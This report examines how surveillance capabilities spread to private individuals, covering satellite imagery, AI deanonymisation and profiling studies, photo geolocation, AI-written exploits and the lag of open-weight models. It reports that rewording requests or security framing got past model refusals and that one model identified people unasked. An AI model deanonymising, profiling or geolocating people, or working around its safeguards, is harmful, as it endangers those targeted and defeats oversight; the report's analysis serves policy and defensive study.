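The first successful US spy satellite, part of the secret Corona programme, returned its film from orbit in August 1960. An aircraft caught the film capsule in mid-air as it descended by parachute. The first pictures showed details as small as about 12 metres, and by the end of the decade Corona's pictures showed objects less than 2 metres across.

Companies needed legal permission as well as the technology, and the US government began to license high-resolution commercial satellites only in the early 1990s, after the end of the Cold War. Ikonos, the first to operate successfully, was launched in September 1999 and took pictures with a resolution of about one metre, finer than Corona's best. Its customers were mostly governments and businesses. In 2005, Google added satellite pictures to Google Maps and released Google Earth, which anyone could use for free. Google had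 acquired the software behind Google Earth by buying Keyhole, a company in which the CIA's investment fund had a stake.

Individuals gained a simple way to choose what a satellite photographs in 2023, when the Texan company SkyFi opened an app that sold new images from about $175. The lag from Corona was 45 years for viewing existing images of a place and 63 years for ordering a new one.

Satellite images can reveal things that governments want to hide. From 2018, Shawn Zhang, a law student in Canada, used Google Earth to find dozens of suspected detention camps in China's Xinjiang region. Satellite images can also help establish where someone took a photograph, but they are too coarse to identify people. In the sharpest widely sold images, each pixel covers a square about 30 centimetres wide, so a person seen from above fills one or two pixels. A car fills roughly 15 by 6 pixels, which is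 enough to tell a van from a hatchback but not to read a number plate.

Better cameras would not change this much, because optics sets a limit. The smallest detail that a telescope can resolve is about

1.22 × wavelength of the light × distance ÷ width of the mirror.

A satellite 500 kilometres up needs a mirror about 3.4 metres wide to resolve details of 10 centimetres in green light. Recognising a face requires details of about a centimetre, which would take a mirror 34 metres wide, five times as wide as the James Webb Space Telescope's. Spy agencies face the same limit. In 2019, President Trump posted a US spy satellite's picture of an Iranian launch site. Analysts put its resolution at around 10 centimetres, which is three times finer than what companies widely sell but still far too coarse to recognise a face.

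A satellite in low orbit also cannot watch a person continuously, because it moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second and has a given street in view for a few minutes at most. Clouds and darkness block ordinary cameras. A customer who ordered a picture every day could see whether a car was in the drive when each picture was taken, but not where it went afterwards.

### Who controls access

The ad buyer, the AirTag owner and the person looking at Google Earth all use systems that companies built for other purposes. Advertisers paid for the auctions, and iPhone owners bought the devices that detect the tags. Serving one more user costs these companies almost nothing, so a private person can get some of the same results as an agency without its equipment or budget.

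The companies that provide this access can also withdraw it. Apple cut off much of the location data from iPhones by adding a permission prompt, and the phone companies stopped selling location data to brokers after bad publicity. Governments that rely on commercial data face this risk too. In March 2025, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to a portal for commercial satellite images. No supplier could switch off Paget's mast, because she owned it. It became much less effective only as operators and phone makers moved away from 2G.

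The lag therefore depends partly on what companies and governments allow. Advertising data took about a year to go from a government contractor to a private demonstration, because advertisers already had access to the system. Satellite images took decades, in part because the US government did not license sharp commercial ones until the 1990s.

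## AI agents that identify and profile people

Going through a year of someone's messages or a month of recordings from a hidden microphone takes a long time. Intelligence agencies pay analysts to do this, and have often collected more than their analysts could review. AI models can now do much of this work for anyone who has the data. AI agents can also search the web for the person behind an anonymous account.

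### The analyst's labour

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier (2023) uses the example of a private detective to distinguish surveillance from spying. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought. A detective hired to spy on them bugs their home or taps their phone, and reports what they said. Mass surveillance became cheap because phones, payment cards and apps record movements, purchases and contacts in a form that computers can search. Mass spying remained expensive because people still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

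Listening to a bug for 16 hours a day over 28 days would cost $22,400 in wages at $50 an hour, the pay rate Bankston and Soltani used for an FBI agent. Tracking a car by GPS for the same period costs $240.

Schneier expected AI to remove this limit. A model can summarise an hour-long meeting, sort millions of conversations by topic or search old recordings for the first mention of a plan. He admits that the models miss things and make mistakes, but says that people do too, and that AI tools improve quickly and anyone can copy them by the million. A later law-journal version, *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026), adds footnotes and still describes the era of mass spying as about to begin. Neither version gives error rates.

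Schneier writes about companies and governments, but his argument also applies to a private person who has collected less data. Someone who installed stalkerware on a partner's phone used to have to read the messages themselves. Now they can ask a chatbot to summarize them or find every mention of a name. They still cannot spy on a whole population, because they have no access to its conversations.

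### Naming the person behind an account

*Deanonymisation* means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person. Skilled investigators have long done it by hand for important targets. In 2013, a US tax investigator, Gary Alford, identified the founder of the online drug market Silk Road by tracing an early forum post advertising the site. In 2008, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov automated the task for structured data, matching "anonymous" Netflix film ratings with public ones on the film site IMDb. Ordinary forum posts lack this structure, and the effort of reading them protected most pseudonymous writers.

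Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents remove that protection. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and had a model summarise each person's posts. An agent then searched the web, compared what it found with the summary, and either named someone or gave up. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. (These figures add up to 337, so one user is unaccounted for.)

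Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a dedicated investigator hours. Two hours of an FBI agent's time would cost $100, at least 25 times as much as one attempt. The $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for a lone amateur would cover 250 to 1,000 attempts.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It correctly named 13 of 25 academics and misidentified 5. Among 36 people who asked for career advice, it correctly named 9 and misidentified 1. The career posts mostly covered general software topics and gave few clues about who wrote them.

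For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline that matches people between two fixed collections of profiles. A model first extracts clues from the posts, such as jobs, places and hobbies. Software then turns each set of clues into a list of numbers, as face search does with faces, and shortlists the candidates with the most similar numbers. Another model reasons over the shortlist and picks one candidate or none. A final step scores how likely each match is to be right, so the user can discard doubtful ones. Precision is the share of matches that are right, and recall is the share of targets found.

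| Task | Targets | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the Hacker News account of someone on LinkedIn | 987 | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Link one person's posts in different Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Link one person's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

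The older method, adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's, found only 0.1% of the targets in the LinkedIn task and 0.4% in the one-year task, even at 90% precision. It was designed for tables of ratings, so its failure on forum posts is not surprising. The newer method's number-matching step alone found 26% in the LinkedIn task, and adding a model that reasons roughly doubled that.

Someone looking for one person could not reach the 67% recall in the last row, because it depends on a tournament in which a model compares thousands of proposed matches with one another. Lermen and colleagues say that this is infeasible with a single target. Without the tournament, recall was 48%. In the film task, people who revealed more were easier to identify. Recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

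Agents can also repeat the older attacks without a purpose-built method. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents two slightly altered film ratings per person and a pool of 1,000 Netflix users. GPT-5 found the right user in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the 2008 method and 53% for Claude 4.5. The researchers also selected 40 search histories, rich in repeated clues, from logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. A web-searching agent made ten identifications that they could confirm from public evidence. Agents may also identify people when the user hasn't asked them to. In a separate test with invented cases, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases when the researchers had asked only for a harmless analysis.

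### What the rates mean for 1,000 targets

The table scales the results up to 1,000 targets like those in each test. The missing Hacker News user counts as "no name".

| Test | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, Hacker News users | 669 | 74 | 257 |
| Agent, Reddit academics | 520 | 200 | 280 |
| Agent, Reddit career posters | 250 | 28 | 722 |
| Pipeline, LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | 542 | 60 | 398 |
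| Pipeline, LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | 451 | 5 | 544 |

Running the agent on all 1,000 would cost $1,000 to $4,000. A company that wants to link forum posts to customer records might accept 74 wrong names. Wrong names matter more if the user means to confront or expose someone, because each one points to a person who did not write the posts. The last two rows show that a stricter setting removes 55 of the 60 wrong names but also loses 91 of the 542 right ones.

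These figures also hold only if the targets are as easy to identify as the people in the tests. If the agent correctly named only 100 of 1,000 people who were more careful, but still gave 74 wrong names, more than two in five of its answers would be wrong.

### Do the results hold for people who hide?

The researchers knew who the 338 Hacker News users were because each had linked to their LinkedIn page from their public profile. A model removed the link, names, usernames and personal websites, but left in employers, home towns, colleagues' names and local businesses the person had mentioned. Somebody who publishes their LinkedIn page has little reason to be vague about such details, unlike a whistleblower or a person hiding from a former partner. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so the recall is probably higher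 than it would be for the general public. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better.

Anthropic, an AI company, published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists, all of whom had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of these correct, though they could not be certain. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true share may be higher, since nobody can confirm every guess. The interviewees had reason to expect anonymity, so they are a better guide to ordinary targets than the Hacker News users.

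The same two researchers got much higher rates in a test where they knew the correct identities. They had a model write 822 invented interviews, using details from the web pages of real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five strongest setups identified the people behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. Because the details came from the web, a search had a good chance of finding them again, which probably explains much of the gap between 47% and 3.4%.

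A larger pool of candidates makes the task harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn task, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. The formula gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though both pools are far larger than any that anyone tested.

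Some targets will have no match in the pool at all, and a good system should then give no name. Precision depends on how common such targets are:

precision = s × r ÷ (s × r + s × w + (1 − s) × f)

Lermen and colleagues estimate that the pipeline would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. To do that, it could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. They tested about 5,000 such people, far too few to measure such a low rate. If the real rate were one in 5,000, about 96% of the names would be wrong. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that someone could search a whole platform for a few identifiable people.

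The models may also have identified the targets from memorized training data, which probably included Hacker News and Reddit. More reasoning time improved the results, which suggests that memorization was only part of the explanation. Wen and Li measured memorization more directly by switching off web search, and three models still named 15% to 28% of the people in the invented interviews. Those people had a public presence, and a model is less likely to have memorized information about someone without one.

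### Can anyone prevent it?

Lermen and colleagues propose that websites limit how much user data a program can download, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures would hinder someone scanning a whole site, but would do less against a stalker, who may need only one account's posts.

AI companies could refuse such requests or watch for them, but the researchers are pessimistic because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. In his plain-language account, *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen adds that agents sometimes refused to help, but small changes to the request got around this. Nobody monitors the use of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its users can remove the safeguards. Lermen advises people with pseudonymous accounts to ask whether a team of clever investigators could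 identify them, because if so, an AI agent probably can too.

Wen and Li tested defences on interviews that the models could identify. When they masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still named the right person in 85% of the interviews. Someone using only one model would succeed less often. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcript errors.

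An instruction to protect privacy worked best, cutting accuracy from 75% to 22%. But the agent had already found the name in 37% of the answers that withheld it. Ko and colleagues found that a similar instruction also made agents worse at their legitimate task. Someone running an open-weight model could leave the instruction out. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five strongest setups in Wen and Li's main test.

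### Compiling a file on someone

Stalkers and blackmailers often want more than a name. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that collects a person's public posts and turns them into a profile. One agent plans the work, one fetches the posts, one extracts personal details, and one removes duplicates and contradictions.

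The researchers ran it on 250 very active Reddit users, each with about 857 posts and comments from five months. It found an average of 86 details per person, and more than half were sensitive, such as health problems and family troubles. It inferred some details indirectly, such as one person's height from a worry about fitting into a small sports car. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every one in which the system had expressed high confidence. They didn't know the users, so they could check only whether the posts supported each detail.

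The system profiled a Twitter user in about 30 seconds for $0.59. From their own attempts, the researchers estimated that a human would need about an hour, which they priced at $30, so the system was about 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper. Profiling the Reddit users would have cost more, because they had written about 36,000 words each on average, compared with about 2,600 for the Twitter users.

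AutoProfiler is weaker evidence that AI can name people. GPT-4 identified 92% of the 100 most-followed individuals on Twitter from profiles with names and places masked, but these people were already famous, and Du and colleagues had told the model to expect a public figure. They also searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten Reddit users with the most identifying profiles. They narrowed each user down to between one and five candidates, and reached a single candidate for only one user.

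Two other results suggest who is most at risk. People who revealed sensitive things tended to give away less about who they were, so many of them were already somewhat careful. AutoProfiler also has little information to use when someone rarely posts. In another set of LinkedIn searches, users with fewer than 300 comments still had about 88 possible matches, while those with more than 800 had about 10.

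Four of the six models never flagged the requests as unsafe. Gemini 1.5 flagged the most, at 8.4%, and users could still get answers to flagged requests. Most of these models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

### Where a photograph was taken

Investigators can often use road signs, plants and buildings to work out where someone took a photograph. General-purpose AI models can now do this too, without special training. For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photographs in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models where each one was taken and compared the answers with those of 268 people with little experience of the task.

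| Who guessed | Usable answers | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 89% | 31 km | 7.5% |

The median errors leave out photographs for which a model gave no usable answer, which makes models that often declined look better. The last column is the fairer comparison because it includes those photographs as failures. On that measure, the best models were about three times as likely as the non-experts to get within 564 metres, California's legal limit for "precise" location data. A circle of that radius covers about one square kilometre, which in a city can contain thousands of homes. Even a successful guess therefore usually identifies only a neighbourhood, and finding a particular home would take further clues.

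Models did worse on pictures of homes than on pictures of people in public places. Luo and colleagues tried five defences, and none was satisfactory. Blurring the obvious clues, for example, left others for the models to use.

Later studies cover more of the world. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used 525 ordinary photographs from many countries and concluded that using such models to find where pictures were taken is practical at scale. *Where on Earth?* (2025) found that web search and longer reasoning did not always help when a picture had few clues, and that scores were up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. A result from California may therefore not apply in a country with fewer pictures online.

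Most comparisons with skilled humans use GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from Google Street View images. In *GeoAgent* (2026), leading models beat six volunteers of beginner or intermediate skill. The volunteers' average errors ranged from 1,720 to 3,751 km, so they were a weak and rather uneven baseline.

Top players are still better, though not by much. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on tasks that included 42 rounds from the game's world championship. The best agent averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000. The human figure was 4,770, but it uses the better expert guess from each round, so it is harder to beat than one player's average. The agents could also move around in Street View to look for more clues, which somebody with a single holiday picture cannot do. *GeoRC* (2026) compared the models' explanations with those of champion players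 and found that the models sometimes invented clues and missed fine details.

Journalists who do this work treat AI as a faster tool that needs checking. The investigative group Bellingcat ran 500 geolocation tests in June 2025, according to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. A ChatGPT model did best, but Google Lens, a free image search tool, beat most of the other AI models. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, had compared the change AI brings to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk", and added that someone still has to check the result (quoted in Willison, 2025).

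### Which parts of surveillance one person gains

Of the five parts of surveillance, AI agents help a lone individual most with *analysis*. Turning a long message history into a usable summary is already *purchasable*, since anyone can paste text into a chatbot. AutoProfiler goes further by deciding which posts to fetch and what to look for, but researchers built it, so for now it is evidence only of *demonstrated* reach.

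*Identification* by AI agents has also been demonstrated, mainly for people who write a lot about their work and lives. It complements face search, which needs a picture. The I-XRAY glasses had already used a language model to pick out names from face search results. An agent can give a user with no special skill a plausible name, but confirming it may still take an investigator's judgement.

AI models can suggest where someone took a photograph, and people can buy this capability too. The estimate is often no more precise than a neighbourhood, and it only shows where the person was when they took the photograph. Following a person from day to day still requires a tracker, advertising data or access to their phone.

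The agents add little to data collection. They gather public posts and web pages quickly, but the systems in these studies did not break into phones or obtain private messages. A user has to get such private data some other way before a model can read it.

*Concealment* is in one respect easier than with a Bluetooth tag, because reading someone's public posts doesn't trigger an alert on their phone. But the AI company can see the requests unless the user runs an open-weight model privately, and Du and colleagues needed four data-centre graphics chips to run theirs.

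## How quickly AI hacking ability spreads from leading laboratories

An AI agent can read someone's private messages for almost nothing, but somebody still has to break into a device to get them. Breaking in remained expensive because few people could write exploits, and software makers relied on that expense. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, writes that eliminating exploits had long seemed unrealistic, and that the aim was instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. In 2026, AI models began writing some of these exploits on their own. How much this helps a lone individual depends on how complete the exploits are and how soon the models that write them become available without safeguards.

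### Exploits written from published fixes

When a software maker fixes a flaw, attackers can study the fix to find where the flaw was. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take specialists weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gave several of the company's Claude models 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. Each model first had to crash the unpatched software, to prove it had found the flaw, and then write an exploit that takes control.

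| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. A Firefox fix was typically public for 19 days before users got the update that contained it. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, or about $2,000 each.

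Xiao and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that a "lone operator" can now turn a month's worth of patches into exploits in an afternoon, "for a few thousand dollars and with no specialized expertise". Mythos Preview produced no exploit for more than half of the fixes, and the eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours. The Windows work cost more than the $10,000 that RAND allows even a professional hacker working alone. Experts had also built the test setup, and in June 2026 a lone operator could not sign up for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given access only to selected organisations.

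An experiment in autumn 2026 came closer to a lone individual's situation because it used a model that anyone can download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions tested, for about $1,000 of computing each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

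Installing updates promptly would not have protected anyone. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's public source code before it ships them to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes without being told which changes they were. The six Firefox versions were the newest available between 17 September and 26 October, so each stayed current for about a week on average. An attacker would have had to keep paying for new exploits to maintain access to up-to-date browsers.

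The price per exploit matches RAND's $1,000 budget for a lone amateur, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work. That sum includes preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, which a real attacker might not need. The experiment supports *demonstrated* reach for a desktop browser if someone without the team's experience could get the same results from the model.

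### The distance to an updated phone

Neither study attacked a phone, and each test covered only part of the exploit chain that a phone attack needs.

| Test | Runs code through the browser | Gets past the browser's protections | Takes over the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Firefox fixes | yes, in one component run separately | not tested | not tested |
| Anthropic, Windows fixes | not tested | not tested | yes, 8 of 21 |
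| Epoch AI, six Firefox versions | yes | yes, far enough to read files | not tested |
| Epoch AI, Chrome | no working attack | no working attack | not tested |

The Anthropic team tested Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, outside the browser. The Windows exploits started from an ordinary user account, which a remote attacker would first have to obtain. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) similarly notes that several flaws the model found in Firefox let code escape from the sandbox only after the attacker has used a separate flaw to get code running inside it.

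Epoch's attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. They also spent around $100,000 on computing to attack Google's Chrome, the usual browser on Android phones, but failed. They warn that better instructions or a stronger model might still succeed.

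Nearly all iPhone browsers, including Firefox, use Apple's WebKit engine, so an exploit for Firefox's own engine would not work there. WebKit's source code is also public, so a fix can become visible before users receive it, but neither study tried to exploit such a fix. Even a working WebKit exploit would be only the first part of the chain, and the rest would have to get past defences such as Memory Integrity Enforcement on recent iPhones. Both results fall well short of the silent attack on an updated iPhone for which brokers advertise millions of dollars.

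However, a spy may be able to read much of what is on an updated phone without attacking the phone itself. According to Ament and colleagues, the Firefox attack could steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep someone logged in, and so let the attacker into some of the victim's online accounts. Many people back up their phones to such accounts, so an attacker who got into the right one could read the backup.

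How much an exploit-writing model helps an attacker also depends on what else they lack. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy. He worries more about private, unmonitored agents that help with every stage of a break-in. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that a real campaign has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. These steps are easier for someone spying on a partner or colleague, who has already chosen the target and can probably get them to open a link. Someone in that position mainly lacks the exploit, so a model that writes one would help them more than it would help an established gang.

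### Cheaper for everyone, further ahead for the richest

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why an ability can spread while its inventors keep their lead. The cost of training a model to a given standard falls over time because chips get cheaper and developers find more efficient methods. More actors can then afford to reach a fixed level of ability (the *access effect*), and every actor gets more ability for the same money (the *performance effect*). The actors who spend the most tend to reach new abilities first.

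The following example is invented. One unit is the training that $1 million buys in year 0, and efficiency improves tenfold every two years.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a model that needs 100 units | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Units for a firm that always spends $1 million | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Units for a laboratory that always spends $100 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
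| Units for a laboratory that spends ten times more every two years | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

After four years, the small firm can train the model that only the laboratories could afford at the start. A laboratory that never raised its budget is still 100 times ahead, and one that kept raising it is 10,000 times ahead. (Ability grows much more slowly than the amount of training, so the difference in what the models can do would be smaller than these ratios suggest.)

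Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, show the same pattern. In summer 2025, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0. By April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, that same month. The open-weight score had risen by about six points and the closed one by about eight. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

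A lone individual gets access sooner than the theory suggests, because the theory concerns the cost of training a model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, since the company that released it has already paid for the training.

"State-grade" can mean two things, and the two effects bear on them differently. In this report it has so far meant a result that once required a government, and the access effect will tend to bring such results within reach of smaller actors. It can also mean whatever governments can do today, a standard that the performance effect keeps raising. Only the first sense matters for summarising a stolen message archive, since a model that does it well stays just as useful after better ones appear. Phone hacking is different because the target changes too. Phone and browser makers use the newest models to find and fix flaws, so an ability that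 would have opened any phone a few years ago may now open only neglected ones. An individual could therefore acquire hacking ability that was once state-grade and still be unable to break into a phone that a state can.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when closed models were as good as the latest open one. Their estimates range from three months to a year.

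The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability in two ways. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may stall through poor long-term planning rather than weak hacking skill. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

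The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was comparable at hacking to closed models released four months earlier. Across all of CAISI's tests, it was comparable to closed models released six months earlier.

Neither institute's figure covered the jump that closed models made in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, shortly before its weights became public. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 wrote no complete exploits in 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best closed models succeeded on an average of 20. Kimi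 K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest publicly released models completed it six or seven times.

Epoch AI's own hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) rate GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

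Other researchers compare models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this method to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and finds that open-weight models trail by about 4.4 months. Lyptus Research (2026) applies it to hacking, with security professionals as the human comparison, and estimates a lag of about six months.

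In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models someone could run at home, on a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

| Who measured | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general index | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | length of general tasks | 4.4 months |
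| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | simulated network attack | almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | hacking tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | all tests together | 6 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | length of hacking tasks | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | general tests on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

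The estimates differ partly because the tests measure different things. Epoch finds a longer lag for hacking than for general ability, while CAISI finds the opposite for GLM-5.2, so it is not clear that hacking spreads more slowly than other skills. Long tasks seem to give longer lags than short ones. The gaming-card estimate is the longest because it excludes the biggest models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives that model's size as 320 billion parameters. Even heavily compressed, it would take up about 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of Epoch's example card. Epoch adds that developers tune small models to particular benchmarks more often than large ones, so the real lag may be even longer.

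Estimates of the lag also depend on when they are made, because the leading models improve in jumps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before this jump, whereas Epoch's October estimate came after it. Error margins add to the uncertainty. Kimi K2.6 came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and beat it only narrowly, although Epoch's average lag for that period is four months.

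A benchmark can also become so easy that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Two months earlier, Epoch had judged that the best models were already close to the highest achievable score on CyberGym. A lead on that test is therefore weak evidence of which model would do better against a real browser.

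Estimates of the lag in hacking ability cluster between four and seven months. They are not fully independent, because Epoch's index includes AISI's tests and results from Lyptus. They also show no clear trend, since AISI found that the lag shrank after 2025, but Epoch's later estimate is back at the upper end of that range.

### What one attempt costs

Open-weight models are easier to obtain and cheaper to use. AISI compared prices for its two kinds of test, and the other figures come from the exploit studies.

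| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the simulated network attack | about $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One Windows exploit from a published fix | about $2,000 (Mythos Preview) | not tested |
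| One Firefox exploit from published fixes | not tested | about $1,000 (GLM-5.3) |

A human expert's 20 hours on the simulated network would cost $1,000 at an FBI agent's rate of $50 an hour, and skilled hackers usually charge more. But the expert would be expected to finish, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average. DeepSeek's very low-priced model made less progress than GLM-5.2. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

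The short tasks are a fairer comparison because both models solved them every time. On these tasks, the open-weight models cost 2.5 to 45 times less. One attempt at the hardest work, such as a browser exploit, still costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, so a lone individual could afford few failures.

### The preparation window

The *preparation window* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and the point when it is available without safeguards to anyone. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She argues that attempts to stop a capability from spreading cannot work for long because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, so she thinks society should use the window to strengthen its defences.

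On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and software maintainers under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months later, in late August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's website in September, said that comparable models had arrived. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts.

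Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous, but others found weak safeguards too. Epoch's team framed its work as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company hosting the model. The claim that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview is more doubtful. Epoch's index suggests a lag of six or seven months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once but still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 has therefore caught up on exploits like those against Firefox, but perhaps not on everything that Mythos Preview could do.

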